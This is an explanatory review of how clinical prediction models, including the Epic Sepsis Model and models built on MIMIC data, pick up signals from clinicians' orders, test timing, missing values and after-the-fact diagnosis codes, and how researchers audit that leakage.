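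Developers can also compare false alarms by treatment status. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a pneumothorax model built by AI coding agents. Images with drains initially accounted for 40% of its false alarms. After the agents worked on this problem, the share fell to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no effect. At its default threshold, the model detected 60% of pneumothoraces overall and 68% of those without drains. It therefore no longer depended on drains to find pneumothoraces, but it still missed almost a third of the untreated cases.

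### Shortcuts that an audit can miss

Even a careful audit by treatment status covers only what someone has recorded or can see. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records often omit subtle properties of the image signal that affect performance. Automatic searches may also miss these properties, because training encourages networks to discard variation that seems irrelevant to the task, so images that differ only in that variation may end up in the same cluster. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that group DRO and related methods have the same difficulty, because they assume developers know or can approximate the groups. Brown and colleagues' shortcut test also requires a recorded attribute.

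Sensitivity is also hard to estimate in groups with very few positive cases. One of the scanner groups that Pedersen and colleagues examined had 10,970 images but only four pneumothoraces. If a model detected three of the four, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

A shortcut can also work equally well in every group. For example, inserting a catheter into a large vein near the lung sometimes causes a pneumothorax, so a model might treat the catheter as a sign of one. If catheters are equally informative in patients with and without drains, an audit by drain status will show no gap. The auditor would have to suspect the catheter and compare the model's predictions for patients who have a pneumothorax but no catheter with those for patients who have a catheter but no pneumothorax.

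## Hospital records re-analyzed for order, timing and code signals

To audit a model for chest drains, researchers first have to identify which images contain one. Traces of care are easier to isolate in tables of hospital data, because many already have their own columns. Researchers can keep those columns, delete the rest and train a model on what remains. If the model is accurate, the traces contain enough information to predict the outcome.

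### The timing of 272 laboratory tests

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the results and the timing of laboratory tests predict survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated between July 2005 and July 2006. The outcome was whether the records still listed the patient as alive in July 2009. They compared 272 tests, almost every test that had numeric results and was given to at least 1,000 patients.

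In the first experiment, the researchers looked only at whether a patient had received a test, ignoring its result and timing. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, having the test predicted whether patients survived for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), even by a strict standard that accounted for the number of comparisons. An order can be a good or a bad sign, depending on why physicians usually place it. Of the 233 tests, 211 were associated with a higher likelihood of death. Blood gas tests, which staff often use when a patient has severe breathing problems, had some of the strongest associations. The other 22 were associated with a higher likelihood of survival. These included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests, which physicians at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups.

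The second experiment added the results and the timing. The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, shows how much timing can matter. Overall, 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. But patients with a normal count taken at an unusual time often did no better than patients with an abnormal count taken at an ordinary time, and sometimes did much worse.

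| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival, low count | Survival, high count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

A blood draw at 4 am is associated with illness because physicians mostly see sick patients at that hour. They also rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are worried.

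For 210 of the tests, Agniel and colleagues could also use the patient's previous test of the same type. They built one model from the results, one from the timing (hour, weekday and the interval between the two tests) and one from both. Every model also included age, sex and race. Results or timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing predicted better than results for 118 of those (68%). When the researchers predicted readmission within 30 days instead of survival, timing was better for 56 of 70 tests.

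For 127 of the 174 tests, the model that used both results and timing did better than the models that used either alone, so the two usually carried different information. Timing alone was best for 21 tests, including folate, and results alone were best for 26, including fibrinogen, a protein involved in clotting.

The comparison also mixes hospital inpatients with people who visited a clinic. Early-morning tests come mostly from inpatients, who are sicker on average, so the hour of a test partly indicates where the patient was. Adjusting for the setting weakened the association between hour and survival but did not eliminate it. Including the hour would probably improve a model less if the model were used only for inpatients. Levels of some substances in the blood also rise and fall during the day, so the hour can reflect biology as well as care.

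The researchers deliberately kept their models simple. Each model used one type of test and left out diagnoses, drugs and medical history. A fuller model might already have most of the information that the hour provides. The 68% comes from comparing results and timing in near isolation, so it does not show how much timing would add to a good clinical prediction model.

### Predictions from a hospital bill

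In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on charges, which are the tests, drugs and other items and services that a hospital lists to prepare a patient's bill. One patient with a heart attack had first-day charges for an electrocardiogram, two blood cultures, a lactate test, aspirin, heparin and two tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The charges show that staff measured troponin twice, but not how high it was.

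The data covered 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 American hospitals from 2013 to 2018. The researchers built models with three sets of inputs. The smallest set contained only patient demographics, the second added details available at admission, such as information about the provider, and the largest also included every charge from the first day. The models predicted death in the hospital, a stay of at least seven days and readmission within 30 days.

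The table compares the AUROCs of the models that included charges with the best published results from models that used full electronic records.

| Outcome | Share of admissions | Model with charges | Full-record model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.7% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 20.7% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the gap as modest, which is fair for predicting long stays but less so for predicting deaths. For deaths, the model with charges ranks 11% of patient pairs in the wrong order, more than twice the 5% for the full-record model.

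The two columns also come from different patients. The full-record models used notes, vital signs and test results from the first 24 hours of care for 216,221 patients at two hospitals. The charges had dates but no reliable times, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm supplied only half an hour of data. The search for the best design for the full-record models took more than 200,000 GPU hours, while the models with charges took less than a day on two processors. These differences probably lowered the performance of the models with charges, but the case mix at the two hospitals could have favored either set of models. Training models with and without test results on the same patients would have shown more clearly how much the results add.

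The paper's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that current models extrapolate from the clinician's thinking. Models with only demographic and provider details captured most of the signal in the full-record models, so part of the 0.89 for death must come from facts such as age rather than from what physicians ordered on the first day.

Charges reflect what staff have found as well as what they suspect. Staff usually give furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, after an examination or test has shown that the patient has too much fluid. The charge for the drug then indirectly records that finding, so it gives a model information about the patient's physical condition, but only after staff have acted.

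The researchers also concluded that the information in a clinician's action depends on context. For example, ordering a troponin test distinguishes patients with suspected heart attacks from other hospital patients, but it distinguishes few patients within a group who have all had heart attacks. The researchers trained one model only on patients with heart attacks and another on all admissions, then tested both on heart attack admissions from 2018. The specialized model did better. Their explanation is plausible, but the specialized model could also have done better because age and other illnesses affect the risk of death differently after a heart attack.

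A model can mislead staff even when it interprets an order correctly. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a physician who orders a test to check for a possible condition with a poor prognosis, then rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that relies on the order may still rate the patient as high-risk until it receives a record of what the physician does next.

### Whether a full model uses the same signal

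The accuracy of a model trained only on order, timing and code signals is evidence that those signals are enough to reach that accuracy. A model trained on the whole record may not rely on them, because other inputs may contain the same information.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will develop a complication. Platelet counts are falling in 80 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900, and physicians order a clotting test for exactly the patients whose platelets are falling. A model has an AUROC of 0.80 whether it uses the order, the falling platelets, or both, so nobody could tell these models apart by their accuracy on stored records.

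A few hours earlier, when platelet counts are already falling but nobody has ordered the test, the platelet model would still have an AUROC of 0.80, while the order model would give every patient the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. A full model could resemble either one, and an experiment that uses only orders cannot show which.

Finding out whether a model relies on clinicians' orders requires testing the full model, for example by scoring patients before their first order, as researchers have done with the Epic Sepsis Model. If a model retrained without the orders is just as accurate, the orders were unnecessary, but the original model may still have used them.

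This limits what developers can learn from the AUROCs of the models with charges. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose these AUROCs as baselines that a model should beat before anyone claims it can guide clinicians. A model with an AUROC of 0.92 for death would pass, but it might get most of its accuracy from orders and only the last 0.03 from laboratory values. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 from vital signs alone would fail, although it might identify patients whom no physician has yet examined. More usefully, the researchers add that the improvement should come from data that do not depend on a clinician's decision, such as raw images, or from data that clinicians find hard to interpret, such as continuous monitoring.

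### How a gap in the record becomes an input

Orders can influence a model even when they are not among its inputs, because a test that nobody ordered leaves a gap in the results. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for using these gaps in prediction models.

Sisk and colleagues use the term "informative presence" when the existence of a measurement carries information about the patient's health, and reserve "informative observation" for the information in the timing and frequency of repeated measurements. In their example of informative presence, one patient has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, and another has none because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a reason to check. In their example of informative observation, one of two intensive care patients has many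 more glucose measurements because that patient's glucose is higher and less stable.

In routine care, a test result is often missing because a clinician judged that the patient did not need the test. Statisticians usually treat a missing value as one that somebody meant to collect but didn't. Software that fills it in with a typical value discards the clinician's judgment.

The simplest way to keep the information is a missing-value indicator, an extra column that is 1 when the measurement is absent and 0 when it is present. Suppose that a model predicts death in intensive care from blood pressure, which every patient has, and bilirubin, a measure of liver function that only some patients have. With an indicator, the model has this form:

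g(P(death)) = β₀ + β₁ × bilirubin + β₂ × blood pressure + γ × missing

Here g is a fixed function that converts a probability into a number without upper or lower limits, such as the logarithm of the odds in logistic regression. The software replaces each missing bilirubin value with a typical one, and γ measures how much the risk of untested patients differs from the risk of tested patients with the same blood pressure and that typical value.

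Suppose γ is −0.69, which halves the odds. For a patient whose bilirubin test gave a typical result, the model estimates a 20% risk of death, or odds of 0.25. For a patient with the same blood pressure but no bilirubin test, the odds are 0.125, or a risk of 11%. The model has the same numbers for both patients, so the difference of nine percentage points comes entirely from the decision to test one of them.

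Leaving out the indicator does not always remove this signal. The software might fill every gap with 14.27, a value that very few real results match exactly. A model built from decision trees, which split patients at cutoffs, can then isolate 14.27 and treat it as "not tested". *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that whatever the software writes into a gap either preserves or erases the signal. A developer may therefore unintentionally pass clinicians' decisions to a model.

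Other methods summarize the pattern of measurement, for example by counting how often staff measured bilirubin in the first day or recording the time since the last measurement. One neural network in the review gradually moves the last known value toward the average as time passes, so that an old result counts for less. Another approach trains a separate model for each combination of available measurements. This avoids assumptions about why a value is missing, but ten measurements that may each be missing produce 1,024 combinations. More elaborate methods treat the patient's true condition as hidden and infer it partly from how intensively staff monitor the patient.

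Sisk and colleagues reviewed 36 articles, 24 of which used indicators or summaries. The articles were research on methods, so this count does not measure how many hospital models contain such inputs.

The pattern of missing values can carry considerable signal even where staff measure a great deal. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* cites a result from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Boston. Missing-value indicators alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.68, well below the 0.89 that the models with charges reached for death. The two figures concern different patients and outcomes, but one likely reason for the difference is that intensive care staff run many of the same tests on everyone, so the indicators carry less information. Some values are also missing for reasons unrelated to judgment,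 such as a disconnected sensor, which removes a whole block of readings.

Sisk and colleagues recommend that developers consider these methods because they can improve predictions. They warn that a model may do worse in a hospital with different testing routines, but say this should not be a concern if the model stays in the setting where it was developed. In the bilirubin example, if a hospital started testing everyone on admission and the second patient's result was typical, the model's estimate of that patient's risk would rise from 11% to 20%, although nothing about the patient had changed.

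Such a change can also happen in the hospital that supplied the training data. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) uses synthetic data to explain how the model itself can cause it. Once clinicians know that a test result helps predict the outcome, they may order the test for different patients, and a missing result then no longer means what it did in the training data. Keeping a model in one setting is therefore a weaker safeguard than the review suggests.

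### Diagnosis codes from after discharge

Coders finalize diagnosis codes after the patient has left, so unlike orders and gaps, the final codes are not in the record when a model makes its prediction. Ramadan and colleagues measured how accurate a model can become from these codes alone.

Researchers used MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. They left out vital signs, laboratory values and drugs, and trained three common types of model to predict in-hospital death from the codes for the same admission. The AUROCs were 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest. Published models that used the same data and many more kinds of input had done worse.

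The codes with the largest effects in the logistic regression explain why. An odds ratio of 98 means that the odds of death are 98 times as high with the code as without it, if the other codes stay the same. That would raise a 2% risk to about 67%.

| Code | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural hemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
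| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |

The intervals for hemorrhage and brain death are so wide that the order of the list means little, but the problem with each code is clear enough. A brain death diagnosis means the patient is already dead, so a model that uses this code repeats the outcome. A cardiac arrest may occur minutes before death. The palliative care code often reflects a decision by clinicians and the family after they have concluded that the patient is unlikely to recover. The do-not-resuscitate code, which was one of the two most important inputs in both of the other models, is similar. Both codes combine late information with clinicians' own prognosis.

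Some codes may reflect how staff document care. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important for XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so that the code indicates a low risk of death.

The researchers tested the models on later admissions and excluded patients who had also appeared in the training data. This did not expose the leak, because coders had assigned the test patients' codes after the fact too. Testing at another hospital would probably not have exposed it either, since coders there also assign the code for brain death afterwards.

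To find out how common the practice is, the researchers searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for studies that used either version of MIMIC. They ranked the studies by citations per year and read down the list until they had 100 that built prediction models. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) included diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against this.

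The 40.2% figure applies to frequently cited studies of one well-known family of databases, not to clinical prediction models in general. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies of private hospital data could be worse, because outsiders cannot inspect the data and often cannot see the code, but they offer no measurements.

The figure also does not show how much the 37 studies overstated their accuracy. Many codes describe long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which staff may have known about from earlier visits. A model that used only those codes would have gained little from hindsight. But MIMIC stores the final list without a history of changes, so a developer cannot tell from it which diagnoses staff knew on the first day. Developers can avoid this problem by using codes from earlier admissions. Notes or problem lists from the current stay may also help if their timestamps are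 reliable.

### Replaying a record in order

Language models can receive late information even more easily, because a discharge summary or complete chart often includes the diagnosis. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by replaying records in the order clinicians could have learned each fact.

The researchers used 300 cases, including 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese hospital and 96 from MIMIC-IV. Software divided each record into events and dated them. If an event's date was uncertain, the researchers released it on the latest plausible day, so that a dating error would delay information rather than reveal it too early. At each checkpoint, which came after a day's test results and before staff made that day's decisions, the systems under test had to recommend tests and treatments. At the last checkpoint they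 also gave a final diagnosis. They never saw the clinicians' assessments, plans or diagnoses.

Diagnostic accuracy at the end of the stay was a poor guide to the quality of earlier decisions. In the Chinese cases, 55.2% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included at least one recommendation or omission that could have caused moderate or severe harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, and 35.2% of those runs contained such a decision. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action. An evaluation that supplied the whole record and scored only the diagnosis would have missed these errors.

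Hindsight could still have biased the grading. The physicians who graded the decisions and the language model that graded every run knew the final diagnosis, although neither saw evidence from after the checkpoint. Chen and colleagues instructed the language model not to penalize a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it, but it still rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians. Hindsight may have raised both figures, but its effect cannot be measured because no group graded the same decisions without knowing the diagnosis.

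The replay also could not remove informative observation. A system received results only for tests staff had performed, so a troponin value on the first evening still indicated that a physician was concerned about the patient's heart. If a system recommended a test nobody had ordered, the record had no result to return, and the system had to continue with the evidence the physicians had chosen to collect.

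## The Epic Sepsis Model before and after clinicians suspect sepsis

When a model scores patients every few minutes, researchers can use stored records to check more directly how much it relies on clinicians' orders. They can discard the scores from after the first order and measure how accurate the remaining scores are. A team at the University of Michigan did this for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018.

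### How version 1 learned what sepsis was

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression that gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic developed it with pooled records from three health care organizations. Its inputs included antibiotics, so the score could rise because a physician had already started treatment.

The model's sepsis label also came from the care patients received. In Malcom's article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, also describes Epic's definition as based on treatment and care. According to Singh, the model learned to predict the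 sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 Michigan hospitalizations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the one American health agencies use and found an AUROC of 0.63.

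At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). Of these, 843 involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Staff gave antibiotics on time anyway in 660 of the 843. A hospital would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient with sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The definition seems to matter a great deal. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite an evaluation in which Cull and colleagues identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's own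 range.

The model's performance also varies from one hospital to another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, prompted by earlier findings of this variation.

### Cutting off the scores at the first order

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well version 1 worked before clinicians acted. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. As a proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis, they used the earliest order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. They calculated the AUROC using each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated the calculation with different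 cut-offs.

| Scores counted until | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 |
| Patient meets the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| First order for fluids | 0.61 |
| First order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| First order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| First order for lactate or a blood culture | 0.49 |
| First of any of these orders | 0.47 |

The 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts sepsis. The 0.62 is almost identical to the 0.63 from 2021, which supports Kamran and colleagues' view that the 2021 study tested scores from before onset. According to Malcom's article, that study instead removed scores from after clinicians intervened.

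Clinicians placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria in 3,193 of the 3,766 cases (84.8%). When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order, the model flagged 20% of the sepsis cases, compared with 38% before the patient met the criteria and 79% by discharge. Its positive predictive value before the first order was 5%, about the same as selecting patients at random, since 4.9% of all the patients had sepsis.

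Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, using the term broadly to include signs that clinicians suspect sepsis. They think the antibiotic input may have contributed to it. The results by type of order cannot confirm this, because each cut-off discards everything recorded afterwards, including new vital signs and laboratory results. The drop before blood cultures therefore does not show that the model relied on cultures.

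Performance dropped only slightly before fluids, but the fluids cut-off changed the scores of fewer than one case in seven. Only 28.5% of the patients with sepsis had an order for fluids, and the median order came four minutes after they met the criteria. The culture and antibiotic cut-offs changed many more scores. A quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before patients met the criteria, and a quarter of the culture orders came at least 4.8 hours before. Yet performance fell further with the culture cut-off, so the amount of discarded time cannot fully explain the drop. Kamran and colleagues suggest that physicians order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would make a culture order a better marker of recognition than an antibiotic given for some other reason.

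### A comparison model without orders

An earlier cut-off makes prediction harder for any model. To estimate how much harder, Kamran and colleagues built a second logistic regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but no orders.

| Model | Before sepsis criteria | Before first order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
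| Model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

Losing orders cannot explain the 0.09 drop in the model that never used them. That drop is a rough estimate of how much the earlier cut-off lowers the performance of a model that relies on the patient's condition. Version 1 fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47, so the remaining 0.06 would come from its greater dependence on what clinicians did. By this estimate, about 60% of version 1's fall would have occurred even if it had not used orders.

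The split is only approximate because the comparison model uses nursing scores, which contain nurses' judgments and may reflect some suspicion of sepsis. The two models also differ in other ways, including who built them and from which records. Still, Version 1 performed slightly better than the comparison model before the sepsis criteria were met and slightly worse before the first order. This reversal would be expected if part of Version 1's advantage came from clinicians' actions.

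### What else the cut-off changes

The record contains much less data at the first order than when patients meet the sepsis criteria. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders by the earlier point and 79 by the later one. Kamran and colleagues divided the cases into fifths by how much data was available at the first order. In every fifth, the model performed worse before the first order than before patients met the criteria, but the gap was smaller in the fifths with more data. Missing data therefore explains some of the drop in performance, but probably not all of it. About 23% of scores came from the emergency department at both points, so the setting had changed very little.

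The choice of patients also affects the result. The researchers excluded people who arrived with sepsis and those who met the criteria or received treatment before staff first measured their vital signs. Excluding these patients, who are often the most obvious cases, makes the test harder but more relevant, because clinicians don't need software to recognize a patient who arrives in shock.

The cut-off did not change for the 573 patients who met the criteria before any of the orders. A separate AUROC for this group would be valuable because early warnings are meant for these patients. Tom Valley, an intensive care physician and coauthor of the study, says in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that hospitals still miss many patients with sepsis.

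Using each patient's highest score creates a less visible problem. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, and the first order usually came even earlier. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. The paper reports order times only for the sepsis cases, so the analysis appears to include scores from the other patients' whole stays. If so, with a score every 20 minutes, a typical patient with sepsis had at most about 15 chances to reach a high score, while a typical patient without sepsis had about 258.

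Suppose a model's scores were independent random numbers. If one patient has n scores and another has m, the chance that the highest belongs to the first patient is n/(n + m). With 15 and 258 scores, that chance is 15/273, or about 5%, so the model's AUROC would be near 0.05 instead of 0.5.

Real scores change slowly, so consecutive scores are far from independent and the bias must be much smaller. But it works in the same direction, and it can explain how an AUROC falls below 0.5. Kamran and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that version 1 was no better than random before clinicians acted, because nobody has calculated what a random model would score under these rules. The comparison with the model without orders is more trustworthy, since the rule applied to both. However, long stays by patients without sepsis would still lower the AUROC more for a score that climbs with every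 new order.

The results are strong evidence that most of version 1's apparent accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians had acted, but weaker evidence that its earlier scores had no predictive value. They also don't show whether the alerts changed care. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, but MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported that its emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when staff could see the alerts. An alert that comes after clinicians first suspect sepsis might still speed up treatment by reminding someone to act.

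### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. The company said it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic began recommending training the model on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset, and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. The new definition was Sepsis-3.

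Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a sequence of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 in 2026 on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth. They used the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a body fluid culture as a proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis. If none of these orders came before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, the cut-off remained the time when the patient met them.

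| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead time to criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead time to first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

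The AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when the researchers moved the cut-off to the first order, whereas version 1's fell by 0.15 in the earlier study. At OHSU, the lead time fell from 10.3 hours to 3.4. Both lead times cover only patients whom the model flagged in time, so they leave out every case in which staff acted first.

Only part of the rise from 0.47 to between 0.80 and 0.90 can be credited to version 2. Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 silently on the same encounters, and its AUROC before the Sepsis-3 criteria were met ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 1 therefore did better at every site than it had in the earlier study, so differences in the patients and the definition of sepsis must explain part of the rise. The best evidence of real progress is that version 2 still beat version 1 at all four health systems, both before the criteria were met and before the first order.

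The largest change was probably the inclusion of emergency patients who went home. At Emory and MetroHealth, patients without sepsis stayed a median of about 5 hours, compared with 86 hours in the study by Kamran and colleagues. Patients without sepsis therefore had far fewer chances to reach a high score, and many had minor problems that are easy to tell apart from sepsis. A test of version 2 in Massachusetts by Dutta and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The AUROC was 0.89 among all their patients, 68% of whom went home from the emergency department, but only 0.75 among those admitted through it. A closer comparison with the 0.47 would include only admitted patients and only scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis.

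### How far to trust the before-recognition result

Version 2 was already sending live alerts during the test by Wong and colleagues, and an alert can help produce the sepsis label used to score it. Suppose that a patient's organ-failure score rises because of dehydration. If an alert leads a physician to order cultures and two doses of antibiotics as a precaution, the patient then meets the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the false alarm is counted as a correct prediction.

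Wong and colleagues point out that the sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the switch and that all four sites had already used alerts from version 1. This makes a large distortion from the switch less likely. But the sites were also using alerts when the historical rate was measured, so it does not establish what the rate would have been without alerts. Different patients could also have received the label without changing the overall rate.

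Because the label requires cultures and antibiotics, the test also counts an alert as false if the patient had sepsis that staff never treated. These would be some of the model's most valuable alerts.

The third caveat is that the study excluded sepsis patients who never had a usable score. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from the first hour if no complete blood count was available, because such scores are unreliable. They therefore had to exclude everyone who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, which removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at OHSU, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

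At the threshold in the table, the model flagged 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded cases count as missed, its sensitivity falls to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The exclusion matters less for judging whether the model flagged sepsis before clinicians suspected it, because there is little time for a warning when a patient meets the criteria within an hour of arrival. But it does show that the model depends on care, since its predictions in the first hour aren't reliable until someone has ordered a blood test and the laboratory has returned the result.

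### Two tests without live alerts

In two other validations from 2026, staff could not see the scores, so version 2 could not influence the labels. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, then tested it on 198,494 later ones. Its AUROC of 0.89 was within the range that Wong and colleagues found, so live alerts are unlikely to be the main reason for the high AUROCs in the Wong study.

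Dutta and colleagues also repeated the cut-off test. Under Sepsis-3, using only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC. The restriction could hardly have lowered it, because they had dated Sepsis-3 onset to the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic, which already excluded most of the later scores. This can also be read more favorably, since it suggests that even without the cut-off, the AUROC of 0.89 mostly reflects the model's performance before those two steps.

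Stopping before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The paper's discussion nonetheless reports no significant degradation before clinical recognition under any definition, which seems inconsistent with this result.

The fall in AUROC may not come entirely from losing information about orders. A precision-based measure, which tends to be higher when more patients have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The lactate analysis therefore probably covered a different group, perhaps only patients who eventually had a lactate order. Such patients are sicker, and it is harder to tell which of them have sepsis. The AUROC was also 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, with no cut-off at any order. Scoring the same lactate-tested patients with and without the cut-off would show how much of the fall comes from the lost information.

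The other silent test, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, covered 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system. It used the general version of the model, without local training. When the researchers used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86. They then assessed the scores hour by hour, comparing a patient's highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

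They argue that the highest-score method overstates the model's performance, but in the study by Kamran and colleagues it probably understated it. The difference comes from how long patients stay. At Tufts, half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than 4.7 hours, so patients with sepsis, whose scores came from a window of up to eight hours, often had at least as many chances to get a high score as patients without it. The same method can therefore raise the AUROC in a study with many short emergency visits and lower it in a study of long hospital stays.

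Hourly results from other hospitals were higher than 0.62. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four. Local training may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that the Tufts researchers compared patients at the same hour of their stay. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and alerts were most frequent in the first two hours. Pooling all hours raises a model's AUROC if it scores new arrivals higher than patients in their second week, even though staff already know who has just arrived.

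When the researchers muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do, the hourly AUROC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm could suppress a later, better-timed alert.

### Which traces of care version 2 still uses

Epic kept some care-process features in the model, although the smaller drop before recognition might suggest that it removed them. Dutta and colleagues list the inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication administration, procedures and previous use of care. Medication administration and procedures directly record what staff have done, and diagnoses and nursing assessments record what staff think.

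Missing laboratory values also reflect the care a patient received. Dutta and colleagues filled in almost none of them and left the rest for the model to handle, so a missing lactate value can lower the score, as the missing bilirubin value did in the earlier example.

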